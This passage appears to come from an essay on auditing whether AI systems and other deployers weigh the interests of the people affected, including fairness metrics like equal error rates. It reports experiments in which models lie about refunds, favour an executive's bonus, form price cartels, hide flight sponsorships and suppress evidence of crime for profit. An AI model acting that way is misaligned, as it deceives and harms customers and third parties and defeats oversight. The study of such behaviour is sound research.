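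Of the 18 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, some rarely lied under the incentive alone and others lied in several areas. Most lied much more when the company explicitly told them to. Further training for honesty reduced lying. One weakness of the test as a measure of concern for customers is that each refund rests on a law or a published policy, so a model might tell the truth only to keep its company out of trouble.

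Another approach is to keep the decision the same and change who gains from it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut investments that would pay off later. The cuts would raise this year's income, and the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if that income reached a target. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to reach it. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance.

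The evidence was better in a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. As a check, So and Imas included an investment that did not affect the bonus, and found no effect. These models seem to have favoured their supervisor at the company's expense, so an auditor has to specify whose interests count as the deployer's.

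Longer simulations let a model find its own ways of exploiting people. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending business and is scored on the money it makes. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lied about paying refunds and formed price cartels. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and didn't lie about refunds, but it also made less money.

Opus 4.8's better conduct may not have caused its lower earnings. The model also did worse on another benchmark, and at its highest setting it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. To measure how much honesty costs, researchers would have to compare the same model's earnings when it pays refunds and when it does not.

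Later models did not keep up Opus 4.8's better behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An auditor could not have predicted either result from the models' greater capability or from Opus 4.8's behaviour.

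### The dispute over equal error rates

A deployer that passes a test of separation, or equal error rates, has usually given something up, because accurate predictors normally fail it. But the people affected do not necessarily gain from what the deployer gives up, so passing does not by itself show that the deployer served them.

Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying. It turns away 10% of the people in group A who would have repaid and 40% of those in group B, and an auditor demands that these two rates be equal.

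The bank could lend to 45 of the 60 applicants in group B with a 40% chance, which would lower that group's rate to 10%. Each of these loans would cost the bank £200 on average and leave the borrower £80 worse off. The total cost of £9,000 would be more than the £6,000 the bank was making. Refusing about 27 good applicants in group A would be much cheaper, at about £1,350. This would raise that group's rate to 40%, and nobody in group B would gain anything.

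A bank with λ = 1 would do neither, because both changes leave the bank and its applicants worse off. It therefore fails the audit, as does the bank with λ = 0. A bank would pass if it cared about equal error rates or feared the auditor, but caring about its applicants' welfare would not lead it to pass.

There is still a case for demanding equal error rates. Creditworthy people in group B bear more of the bank's mistakes, through no fault of their own. Hardt and colleagues argued that the demand shifts the burden of poor prediction onto the decision-maker, who can respond by predicting better. If the bank could identify the 24 of the 60 less promising applicants in group B who would repay, it could lend to them and make £2,400. The bank already has some reason to pay for this information, and the threat of failing an audit would give it more.

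Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In one example, a teacher marks two classes. In each class, 80% of the B grades are correct, and the rest go to students who deserved an A.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Students who deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
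| B grades given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving A students who get a B | 10% | 40% |

Long argues that a student in class 2 who wrongly gets a B can't call the error rate there unfair just because it is four times as high as in class 1. The teacher uses the same standard in both classes, so, according to Long, the student has no reason to wish to be in class 1. Long concludes that a higher error rate is not itself grounds for complaint if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

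The argument is convincing when the decision ignores group membership, because the same essay would then get the same grade in either class. It is less convincing when the decision-maker uses the group as evidence. In the model of police searches, an innocent motorist has a one in three chance of being searched in group A and a one in five chance in group B, and so has good reason to prefer group B. Long could reply that the motorist's complaint is about the use of group membership, not the error rate. Even so, an auditor would notice the problem through the error rate.

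Long also objects that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the group it is supposed to help. Suppose a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, and Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate. To equalize the rates, it would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would receive the money.

Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. If courts needlessly detain a large share of one community, the harm may compound, and a gap in error rates can indicate miscalibrated scores or deeper inequality. Long also accepts different thresholds for different groups when mistakes harm one group more, as needless pretrial detention may harm Black defendants more. The caring police officers had this kind of reason for using two thresholds.

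On Long's account, a threshold reflects how the decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against another. Thresholds are therefore better evidence than error rates of whether the decision-maker cares about the people affected. For instance, the banks with λ = 0 and λ = 1 use different thresholds. Equal error rates can distinguish a profit-maximizer from some other deployers, but they are the wrong standard for judging whether the deployer gives weight to applicants' welfare.

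### When failing carries a penalty

These tests become less informative about motives once a failure has consequences. Suppose a regulator fines any monopolist that charges more than 0.50. A seller that cares only about profit loses 0.0025 by cutting its price from 0.55 to 0.50. If the regulator has a 10% chance of catching a violation, any fine above 0.025, about an eighth of the seller's profit, makes it worth complying. Sellers with λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 will then both charge 0.50, so the auditor cannot tell them apart.

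Doing more than the rule requires is still informative. A seller with λ = 0.5 would charge 0.40 with or without the fine. But an auditor would have to rule out selfish reasons for going further, such as leaving a safety margin around the limit.

None of this matters if the regulator only wants lower prices, and penalties may be needed to get them. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues observe in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) that owners of machine-learning systems usually have no incentive to adopt measures that protect users from biased information, and that they often argue such measures limit their freedom of expression or business.

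Enforcement works less well when the criterion is only a proxy for the interest the regulator wants to protect. If a regulator fined the bank for unequal error rates, a bank that cared only about profit would comply in the cheapest way, by refusing good applicants in group A. It would pass the audit but leave its applicants worse off than before.

Motives also matter in cases the rules don't cover. A fine for false statements about refunds could make the phone company's chatbot honest about refunds without making it mention unused extras. To learn how a system will behave in such cases, an auditor needs some tests with no penalty for failing. Publishing the results can itself be a penalty if customers read them, so it may be best to keep some results confidential.

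### Leaving other people's protection to the law

One could object that a system should give weight only to its deployer's interests, within the law, and leave legislatures to decide how to protect everyone else. People hire lawyers and estate agents on roughly these terms. A seller's agent with λ = 0.5 would give away the seller's money without asking, at a rate chosen by an unelected AI developer.

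*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) proposes as a starting point that AI agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their users to do. Guidance for Claude in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Under this guidance, Claude should also weigh possible harms against benefits, which goes further than the law.

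An auditor who holds the law-only view would drop some of the tests above and keep others. Recommending an expensive flight is normally legal, but hiding that an airline paid for the recommendation may not be. Wu and colleagues say this concealment could violate American rules against deceptive practices. On average, the models they tested hid the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned a sponsored flight, so many of the models might fail even this weaker standard.

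The view is reasonable where the law covers the harm and somebody enforces it. But the law doesn't help the customer with the unused extra unless it requires the company to point the extra out. Legal protection can also shrink while the systems stay the same, as it did when federal agencies dropped disparate-impact liability.

Serving the deployer within the law differs from maximizing the deployer's objective. Suppose breaking a rule would gain a company £1,000, with a 10% chance of a £5,000 fine. The expected fine is £500, so a system that maximizes only the company's profit will break the rule and try to reduce the chance of a fine. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents to maximize a company's profit. In most cases, the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it.

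A system that leaves other people's protection to the law has to obey the law even when breaking it would benefit its deployer. An auditor can only check this by testing such cases, for example by giving the system a chance to delete a damaging record without anyone noticing.
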